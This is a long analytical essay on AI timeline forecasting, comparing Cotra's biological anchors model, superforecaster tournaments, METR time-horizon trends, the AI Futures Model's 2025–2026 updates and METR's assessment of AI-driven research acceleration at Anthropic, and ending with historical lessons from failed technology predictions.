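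Cotra's own median requirement of 3×10^34 FLOP with 2020 methods leads to a similar date without that judgement. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2025, training Grok 4 was equivalent to a run of about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is 5.4 orders of magnitude short of the requirement. Growth of fifteen times a year (fivefold from compute and threefold from algorithms) would close the gap in four and a half years, around the start of 2030. If algorithms improve twofold a year throughout, the date is late 2031, and if they improve tenfold a year, it is early 2027.

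These dates ignore Cotra's limits on gains in algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to reach the thousandfold limit for the medium-horizon anchor. At threefold a year it takes a little over six, so efficiency would have nearly reached the limit by the end of 2026. If the limit is real, growth in training compute has to close the rest of the gap alone, and the date moves to about 2032. In 2022, well before most of these measurements existed, Cotra moved her own median from 2050 to 2040.

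### How tournament forecasters answered the same questions

Cotra's errors look smaller beside the forecasts that other people were making. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accurate prediction. Some questions closely matched Cotra's inputs, and 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of them. Hadshar sets their median answers beside Cotra's, using her 2022 figure for computation per dollar:

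| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2 years at first, then longer | 8.4 years |
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8×10^18 in 2025 | 7×10^17 in 2024 |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

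Multiplied together, the superforecasters' rates give growth of only about 2.0 times a year. In Cotra's model, those rates produce a median of around 2090, and even the forecasters' most aggressive answers produce 2065. Their forecast of slow growth in spending made the largest difference. Many of them started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier, while Cotra asked how much a company or government would eventually be willing to pay. By 2023 their figure for the largest training run in 2024 was already too low, although they made it two years after Cotra made hers.

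The tournament forecasters predicted algorithmic progress better than Cotra did, but they deserve little credit for this, because the tournament asked about image classification itself and they didn't have to adjust for a harder task. The price comparison is unfair to them, because they were asked about the retail price of a chip, while Cotra was estimating what large companies pay.

The forecasters probably would not have accepted Cotra's model. With their inputs, the model gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. In a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance, though for a slightly different test, a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. The superforecasters gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070.

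Some of the shorter forecasts by superforecasters and AI experts have come due. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers four measures of AI progress, including a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that result a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. Across all four measures, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so a general doubt about new technology does not explain their low estimates for AI. Over all 38 questions that had come due, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. That is mildly encouraging for compute-based forecasting, though many of those questions concerned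 things that change slowly.

Formal models that ignored the details of AI did no better. Epoch AI reviewed timeline models and found that those based on the history of other technologies and research goals gave later dates than Cotra's biological anchors model. Most of the alternatives available in 2022 were therefore further from today's forecasts than hers was.

### The critics' record

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, thought the whole method was unsound. He saw no reason to estimate how much computation engineers would need from the amount used by brains or evolution, and he expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander compares this to flight, which went from impossible in 1900 to possible by 1920 because of an advance that no trend in existing machines would have captured. Yudkowsky also argued that if existing methods would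 not produce transformative AI until the 2050s, researchers had thirty years to find better ones, so it should come sooner whether or not deep learning succeeded.

Alexander replies that the strange anchors hardly matter, because the very high and very low estimates cancel out and a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours or days gives almost the same median by itself. He also thinks experience has favoured the middle of the range. By early 2026, models could do many tasks that take people hours without being transformative, which suggests that a horizon of seconds is too short. Few human projects need years of unbroken work by one person, so the longest horizons look unnecessary. The comparison is loose, because Cotra's horizon concerns how soon trainers can score a model, and a model trained on short steps may still finish long tasks. Cotra's own trial with equal weights also showed that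 the estimated chance of early arrival can change greatly even when the median barely moves.

Alexander thinks no new approach has appeared. Performance has continued to rise fairly predictably with scale, and he considers the reasoning models of 2024 too small a change in the trend to explain an error of twenty years. That seems a little too dismissive. The best scores on Epoch AI's capability index have risen much faster since those models appeared. Part of their advantage comes from working longer on each problem, which Cotra's calculation of training compute leaves out. The transformer's large share of algorithmic gains also shows that a trend can look smooth even when a single discovery contributes much of it. Still, deep learning has advanced far faster than Cotra expected without being replaced. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, but the reason he stressed most, that a new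 approach would arrive, has not yet been needed.

Yudkowsky also thinks the error did damage. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he invited readers to refute his belief that Open Philanthropy, which had sponsored Cotra's work, let poorly founded late timelines control its funding and promoted them over saner views.

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist made a narrower complaint, that the model's many parts disguised its dependence on one or two assumptions. He concentrated on Moore's law, the long-running growth in the power of computer chips. He argued that if computing keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, someone can eventually afford any requirement, even a rerun of evolution, and the rest of the analysis adds little. Alexander answers that every forecast has background assumptions, and that the model is still useful because it calculates when the requirement becomes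 affordable. Nostalgebraist was right that the model depended on one or two assumptions, but the input that failed was the forecast of algorithmic progress rather than Moore's law. He had mentioned only in passing that this forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers.

The objection that has held up best came from Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, who said that Cotra had treated the growth rates as fixed numbers, which made the forecast overconfident. As a rough calculation, suppose she had given a one-in-four chance to growth of 10.7 times a year. The probability of arrival by 2032 is about 50% at that rate and roughly 10% at her own rates, so the weighted average is 20%. Allowing for that uncertainty would have doubled her probability of early arrival without changing her best guess for any input. Hobbhahn also guessed that algorithms would improve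 faster than Cotra assumed, although he had two more years of data than she did.

### Does the method at least bound the date?

Karnofsky, who had used Cotra's work in his own writing, defended it on different grounds. In Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the criticisms. He accepts that obstacles other than compute could greatly delay transformative AI and that a breakthrough in algorithms could bring it much sooner. He therefore uses the model to decide which probabilities are reasonable:

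| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | About 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two-thirds | One-third to 90% |

The case for 2060 is that by then developers could afford almost any training run that Cotra thought might be necessary, and would have had forty years to solve the other problems. By 2100 they could afford to repeat all the computation in the history of animal evolution. Neither claim depends on knowing the exact size of a brain-like model, which is why Karnofsky thought the bounds could hold despite large errors in the anchors.

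The forecasts were much less protected against errors in the growth rates. Karnofsky called Cotra's estimates of those rates very simple and saw plenty of room to improve them, but he did not expect the overall picture to change radically. Cotra's model gave transformative AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, yet corrected versions put the median at 2030. Someone who now expects it around 2030 would give it well over a 50% chance by 2036, a view Karnofsky said he would find hard to sympathise with. His lower limit of 10% for 2036 still looks reasonable, and it was bold when the median superforecaster gave less than a 4% chance by 2070. Transformative AI may still not arrive by 2036, but his upper limit was too low, because within five years many informed people gave a probability above it.

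The bounds for 2060 and 2100 look stronger than when he wrote, since compute has grown faster than the model assumed. They still depend on the other obstacles being overcome, because the present pace cannot continue for long. If the cost of the largest run started at $1 billion and grew 3.5 times a year, it would reach about $276 trillion after ten years, more than the world economy produces in a year. Spending growth must slow well before that, and if transformative AI has not arrived by then, each further tenfold increase in compute will take longer.

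## What do the newest forecasts rest on, and why are they decades apart?

In 2020 Cotra used brains and evolution to estimate how much computation transformative AI would need, because no model was yet good enough to be a better guide. By 2025 models could do hours of skilled work, and forecasters could measure how quickly that amount was growing. The forecasting model that AI Futures Project published in December 2025 still projects compute, but it estimates how much is needed from measured performance on software tasks instead of a biological anchor. In November 2026 its builders forecast that AI would probably be able to replace all human AI researchers sometime in 2027. Six months earlier, the median expert on a forecasting panel had put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

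### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

Several of the newest forecasts use the time horizon, a measure from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and gives the same tasks to a model. Models usually manage the short tasks and fail at the long ones. METR fits a curve to the success rates and finds the task length at which the model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. A 50% horizon of five hours means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours, however long the model takes.

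Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 held the record early in 2026, with a 50% horizon of about five hours. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, which pointed to just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. *METR Time Horizons* reports faster growth among recent models alone, with horizons doubling about every three and a half months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

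To get a date from the trend, a forecaster also has to choose the horizon at which the AI in question will have arrived:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / present horizon)

In May 2026 METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Nobody knows the required horizon. Kokotajlo, writing for AI Futures Project, wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. Starting from the Mythos figure, and counting a working year as 2,000 hours, the formula gives these dates:

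| 80% horizon required | Doublings needed | Date if horizons double every 4 months | Date if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 5.8 | Spring 2028 | Autumn 2029 |
| One working year | 9.3 | Mid-2029 | Autumn 2031 |
| 100 working years | 16.0 | Autumn 2031 | Autumn 2035 |

The trend may also speed up. A machine that outperforms people at tasks of any length has an infinite horizon, so if such machines are possible, steady doubling can't describe the whole path to them. If the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 100 years after 33 months instead of 64, and becomes infinite after 40. Kokotajlo prefers such a curve for theoretical reasons. When he tried steady doubling in December 2025 and left his other settings alone, the date for the full automation of coding became 2034, five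 years later than before. Steady doubling every four months gave 2030.

The measure has other weaknesses. Kokotajlo suspects that the people who set the times for the longest tasks were more skilled than those who set the times for short ones. All the tasks are in software, where AI companies concentrate their efforts, and the result also depends on which software tasks are chosen. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively puts the 50% horizon on easily checked software projects between a month and several years as of 1 March 2026, when the horizon on METR's own tasks was measured in hours. Long tasks are also expensive to build and time, and Kokotajlo worried that METR would give up measuring horizons by 2027. METR's review of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns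 that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### How the AI Futures Model works

METR's simple extrapolation assumes that whatever has been driving progress will keep growing at the same rate. The December 2025 AI Futures Model is meant to represent the drivers themselves. In this model, developers need compute both to train AI models and to run the experiments that lead to better methods. People and, increasingly, AI do the research. Their work and the experiments together improve the software, and better AI then takes over more of the research, as in Davidson's model.

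The model separates coding, the work of building and running experiments, from "research taste", the ability to choose promising directions, pick the right experiments and learn from the results. The first milestone, the Automated Coder, is reached when a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Automating coding helps less and less because experiments still have to wait for computers. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it drives most of the later progress. The Superhuman AI Researcher matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers unnecessary. Next comes Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

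The gap between these milestones could be months or many years. Under the median settings of Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last if only taste improves, so keeping up the pace requires growing compute. But in 38% of the simulations, each doubling is faster than the last even without more compute.

AI Futures Project is open about how much of its model is guesswork. It takes the growth of compute and the past trend in horizons from data, but it guesses what horizon AI would need to fully replace human coders and how much horizon growth will speed up. It estimates how fast research taste improves from how quickly AI passed through the range of human ability on other measures, which may be a poor guide to research judgement. It also assumes that the supply of training data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland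 thought that a data shortage might delay progress and that the model probably contained mistakes he hadn't found, so he set his own median at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030.

### How the authors' dates have moved

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, came with an earlier forecasting model. Its main milestone was the Superhuman Coder, which is somewhat more demanding than the Automated Coder. With Lifland's settings that model gave a median of December 2028, though Lifland's own median was 2030. The later forecasts run as follows:

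| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The forecasts moved later in December 2025 mostly because the model changed. With the settings at their medians, the forecast arrival of the Superhuman Coder moved five years, from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can code unaided. The old model had unintentionally treated software improvements as never getting harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated the help from early AI. Another year came from including experiment compute, which the old model had left out, and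 another from projecting slower growth in compute and staff. Changes to other settings added the last year, and only about 0.6 years of that reflected time horizons growing more slowly than expected.

In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) relied mostly on new evidence. It added three recently tested models and an updated version of METR's measurements. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also made a judgement that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of one year rather than three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

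The August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), added new methods but barely changed the dates. Its authors wanted a substitute for the time horizon because nobody can say which horizon is long enough. They prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the excess over 1. Kokotajlo estimated that the current uplift is 2, that the excess doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

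The calculation's weakest input is the present uplift. A METR experiment measured only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The average in an Anthropic staff survey was 4. The same calculation gives spring 2030 with an uplift of 1.04 and September 2027 with an uplift of 4.

The third method extrapolates the revenue of AI companies until it rivals the whole economy. In December 2025, AI Futures Project put that revenue at about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year, which would bring it to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that growth has picked up, from 4.7-fold in 2025 to an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. But every fast-growing technology sector has eventually levelled off, and nobody knows how much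 revenue would correspond to AGI. AI Futures Project found it mildly encouraging that the three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Three months later they replaced these forecasts because of evidence from inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

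According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited the researchers in and that METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though it accepts free use of their models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

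The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this gap could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

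Any estimate of acceleration from a short series depends heavily on when the faster period is assumed to begin. In Anthropic's own analysis of Mythos Preview earlier in 2026, for example, growth sped up 1.86-fold if the faster period began with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28-fold if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6, according to *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos*. METR had more data, including scores for models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks these unreleased models show that the faster pace has continued, whereas the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos followed by a return to the old pace.

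METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so the acceleration must have another cause. It guesses that AI's own contribution accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

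The 80% figure rests largely on evidence that readers can't see. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

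### What a doubled pace implies

Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks a doubling is more important than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons that effective compute depends on training compute and software efficiency, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software efficiency has to supply all the extra growth. Let s be software's share of the old growth, measured on a logarithmic scale. To double total growth, software efficiency must grow 1 + 1/s times as fast as before, which is 3 times if software supplied half of the old growth and 2.5 times if it supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

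Next she asks how much faster the researchers must be working. They need computers as well as time, and she assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of software progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, doubling the pace of software progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, AI must now be multiplying research labour about tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their uplift at about twelvefold.

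The answer depends a good deal on the assumption of equal importance. If labour had an exponent of two-thirds instead of one-half, a twofold to threefold gain in software progress would need only 2.8 to 5.2 times as much labour, and with an exponent of one-third it would need 8 to 27 times as much. The match with the staff's own estimate is weak support, since self-reports have been far above the one experimental measurement. Still, Cotra's main inference holds under all of these exponents, because software is only one source of progress and labour is only one input to software. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

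Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, work out that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Only three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model's distributions, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November 2026. They responded with several new estimates of when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive:

| Method | Date |
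|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

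All the authors now think this AI will probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Lifland's forecast changed the most. In August he expected an Automated Coder in January 2030, and in November he expected a more advanced system about two years before that.

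The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them use data from Anthropic, and some use the same staff surveys. The February 2027 date is the least convincing because it comes from runs to which the model had assigned a very low probability, and the authors could not establish why the model had been wrong. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026.

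If a model gave a result less than a 4% chance, the model may be wrong or the measurement may be too high. METR's own range is consistent with the second possibility. If Anthropic's progress has sped up only 1.3-fold and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, AI's contribution is a speed-up of about 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz himself doesn't find the result puzzling. He thinks people at the AI companies had been describing this acceleration for some time, and that anyone surprised by the report should have believed them sooner.

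### The forecasters who expect a longer wait

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

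The experts' dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the chance they gave for each date by the chance they gave that it arrives this century at all yields roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The year with an even chance therefore falls after 2050, somewhere in the 2050s or early 2060s.

Surveys of AI researchers are harder to interpret, as the gap between 2047 and 2116 in Grace and colleagues' results shows. AI Futures Project takes that survey's sensitivity to wording as a sign that most experts haven't thought much about the question. The researchers' forecasts for all tasks also became about 30% shorter between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which suggests that their views were far from settled.

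Epoch AI's work gives reasons to expect delay. Its projections imply that growth in training compute will slow, and progress will then have to come increasingly from software. It is uncertain whether automated research could provide that progress. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* includes a July 2026 report by the economist Phil Trammell, who argues that even millions of virtual researchers may be limited by how well anyone can divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. Most models of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, leave out this limit.

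Trammell's argument applies most clearly to additional copies of a researcher. It is weaker if AI speeds up each line of work, as in Cotra's picture of ten days passing in one. AI labour will probably do some of both. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI argued in November 2025 that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise and needs experiments to make progress. METR's assessment is better evidence than anything they had then, but it came from observing a company at work rather than from a controlled experiment.

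Epoch AI has also found evidence that favours early dates. In April 2026 it reported strong signs that progress had accelerated on three of four capability measures, and it attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. But in July it found that leading models did not improve at all over 30 games of the board game Earthborne Rangers and scored far below human experts. If AI still cannot learn on the job, it may automate research that has clear tests of success well before it can replace most office workers.

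### Why the dates differ

Part of the gap exists because the forecasts are for different events. A Superhuman AI Researcher has to excel at one occupation, and its forecast date is for when it first exists. LEAP's AGI has to excel at every mainly non-physical occupation, and a system that makes AI researchers unnecessary might still perform poorly for a while in law or nursing administration. Most of the LEAP panel also has to agree that AGI exists, which could take years.

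The experts' other answers suggest that the strict test matters. The same survey asked how much AI would affect society by 2040, using forecaster Nate Silver's scale for comparing technologies. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that the effect would be at least as large as agriculture's, well above the roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039 that their other answers imply. Some of them evidently expect AI to transform the world before it meets the panel's definition of AGI.

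But definitions can't account for most of the gap. AI Futures gives about even odds that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028, and that is at least as hard as LEAP's test of ability. The two groups disagree mainly about how long it will take to get from automating AI research to automating everything. The milestones will come close together if AI researchers can quickly remove each remaining weakness, but they could be decades apart if progress has to wait for new chips, real-world data or slow experiments.

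The two groups also disagree about the next few years, so some of their forecasts can soon be checked. The median expert on the panel expected a model to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings above the Mythos measurement. The horizon would reach it around October 2026 if it doubles every four months, or February 2027 if it doubles every seven. Reaching it only in mid-2030 would require a doubling time of about three years. The experts' median forecast for the longest horizon by the end of 2026 was also only 3.4 hours, which the Mythos result almost reached before the survey had closed.

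Some of the remaining gap comes from when the surveys were done. LEAP's members answered six months before METR's report, and Grace and colleagues' respondents answered before the first reasoning models appeared. But in April 2026, when LEAP's panel had much the same public evidence, Lifland and Kokotajlo already expected an Automated Coder between 2028 and 2030. Surveying the panel again would probably produce earlier dates but not close the gap.

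### Should the distribution stay broad?

In his essay for Forethought, Ord counts this disagreement itself as evidence, since informed people have studied the question and still differ by decades. Anyone who holds a narrow distribution must think the others are very unlikely to be right, although in a disagreement between equals the other side is right about half the time. Many forecasters are also unsure individually. In Epoch AI's summary of the leading estimates in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. Ord thinks it would be reasonable to average the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil. Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord's own distribution for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. It has much the same shape as Kokotajlo's but is broader.

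The argument is good advice for anyone who would otherwise pick a favourite forecaster. It is weaker when experts disagree because they are answering different questions or answered before important evidence appeared, since such disagreement is no reason to be unsure about the date of a particular milestone. Ord also wrote before METR's report. A forecaster who learns that AI may already be doubling the pace of research at a leading company should give less weight to views formed when this looked unlikely.

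Some forecasters had already narrowed their distributions. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave their 80% intervals for the arrival of the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070, even though his median was only about two years later than Kokotajlo's. Both expected early arrival, but Lifland left much more room for an unknown obstacle to delay it by decades.

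A rough calculation shows how far new evidence should narrow Ord's distribution. He gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years. If METR's findings are five times as likely in a world where it arrives that soon as in one where it arrives later, Bayes' rule raises that chance to about 56%, and the median falls from twelve years away to less than five. Later dates all become less likely by the same factor, so the chance that transformative AI is more than 100 years away falls from 10% to about 6%, and the upper end of the 80% interval moves from 100 years to somewhere around 50.

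For the upper end of the forecast to fall within five years, the findings would have to be 36 times as likely if transformative AI arrives early as if it arrives later. Benchmark scores from a single company seem unlikely to provide evidence that strong, especially when analyses of those scores put the acceleration anywhere from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold.

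## Why is the date of a breakthrough so hard to predict?

Forecasters of AI, like forecasters of other technologies, usually agree more about where the technology is heading than about when it will arrive. Several of the best-known wrong predictions came from scientists and inventors when they or their colleagues were only a few years from success. People have retold these stories so often that the details need checking before anyone draws a lesson from them.

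### Wright, Rutherford and Fermi

In the summer of 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright tested a glider in North Carolina that produced much less lift than they had calculated. Wilbur went home discouraged and made a prediction that was later recalled in three different ways. *Great Aviation Quotes* reproduces a speech he gave in Paris on 5 November 1908, in which he recalled telling Orville that "men would not fly for 50 years". In a passage quoted in *Not within a Thousand Years*, he recalled predicting that people would fly one day, but not within the brothers' lifetime. Orville remembered the figure as a thousand years. Wilbur was 34 in 1901, so the first two versions roughly agree, and the thousand years looks like an exaggeration.

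After Wilbur Wright predicted that flight was fifty years away, he and his brother built a small wind tunnel, tested more than 200 wing shapes and replaced the published figures for air pressure, which they had come to distrust, with their own. They made their first powered flight in December 1903. Fifty years may have been a sensible guess based on the old figures, and Wilbur could not allow for the better ones because nobody had them yet.

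At a meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford reviewed 25 years of work on splitting atoms. According to *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the report in *Nature*, he warned people who hoped to get power this way that "such expectations are the merest moonshine". In a longer version, from a 1939 biography, he thought it unlikely that anyone would ever control atomic energy on a commercial scale. A third version limits the remark to the methods and knowledge of the time. If he did add that limit, he was right, because the experiments he described used far more energy than they released.

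The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* reports that the physicist Leo Szilard read about the talk in *The Times* and thought of a way round the problem while crossing a London street on 12 September, though historians dispute the exact date. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, each of those could split another atom, and the reaction would keep itself going. Szilard did not know which element would behave like this, and his first candidate, beryllium, was wrong because of an error in the published mass of helium. The first working chain reaction came on 2 December 1942, nine years after the talk. According to the *Nature* report, Rutherford himself had expected the neutron, the missing ingredient, to become a very powerful tool for research.

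Enrico Fermi led the team that built the 1942 reactor. Early in 1939, Szilard wanted to know whether Fermi took chain reactions seriously, so the physicist Isidor Rabi went to ask him. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, Fermi first answered "Nuts!" When Rabi pressed him, Fermi said he meant there was a remote possibility, which he then put at 10%. His estimate, which writers often cite as a failed forecast, didn't include a date. A single case also can't show that the 10% was wrong, because things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten.

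### Why a collection of misses proves little

People repeat forecasts that went badly wrong and forget the ordinary ones, so a list of famous misses is almost no evidence of how often forecasters are wrong. These three forecasts were also all too doubtful, and misses in the other direction are just as easy to find.

Even aviation's pioneers misjudged how soon breakthroughs would come. In January 1908, Wilbur Wright wrote in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* that three aviators in France had promised to surpass the brothers within three months, but had not done so two years later. He was still defending his own forecast that anyone else would need at least five years. Yet ten months later he told an audience in Paris that a mistaken forecast in 1901 had cured him of all prediction.

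Fusion power is the standard example of a technology that keeps taking longer than predicted. The physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades, but seventy years later no power station ran on fusion. Early AI researchers made similar mistakes. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years.

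Recent AI forecasts can look too optimistic or too cautious, depending on which ones are collected. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, grades public predictions selected as the loudest. By August 2026, it had settled five and marked four of those as missed, all because AI progressed more slowly than predicted. The misses included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Bold predictions attract more attention, so this record probably makes forecasters look more over-optimistic than they are.

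A lucky guess at the date of a breakthrough is poor evidence that such dates can be predicted. H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free* put the discovery of artificial radioactivity in 1933, within months of the real date, but it also put an atomic world war in 1956, which did not happen.

### Scoring whole lists of forecasts

A fairer test is to score every item on a complete list of old forecasts. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes one of the clearest attempts. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight experts from science and industry rate each item on a scale from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one the judge found baffling. A forecast counted as accurate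 if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45% met that standard.

Albright found that the judges rated about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications as accurate, but fewer than half in every other field. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business, while the worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

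The forecasts about computing probably did well because the cost of computing was falling along a steady trend that Kahn and Wiener could extend. Their success is encouraging for forecasts based on computing power, but it is weak evidence that such forecasts can predict dates. The forecasts covered 33 years, so a judge could mark the prediction that businesses would use computers as correct whether that use spread in 1975 or 1995.

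Kahn and Wiener's confidence was a bigger problem than their accuracy. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the list. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker, but they also printed a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, with odds ranging from five to one against to five to one on. The top of that range is an 83% chance, so they must have given each item on the main list a higher chance than that. When untrained people answering general-knowledge questions say they are 90% sure, they tend to be right 70% to 80% of the time, which is much better than Kahn and Wiener's 45%.

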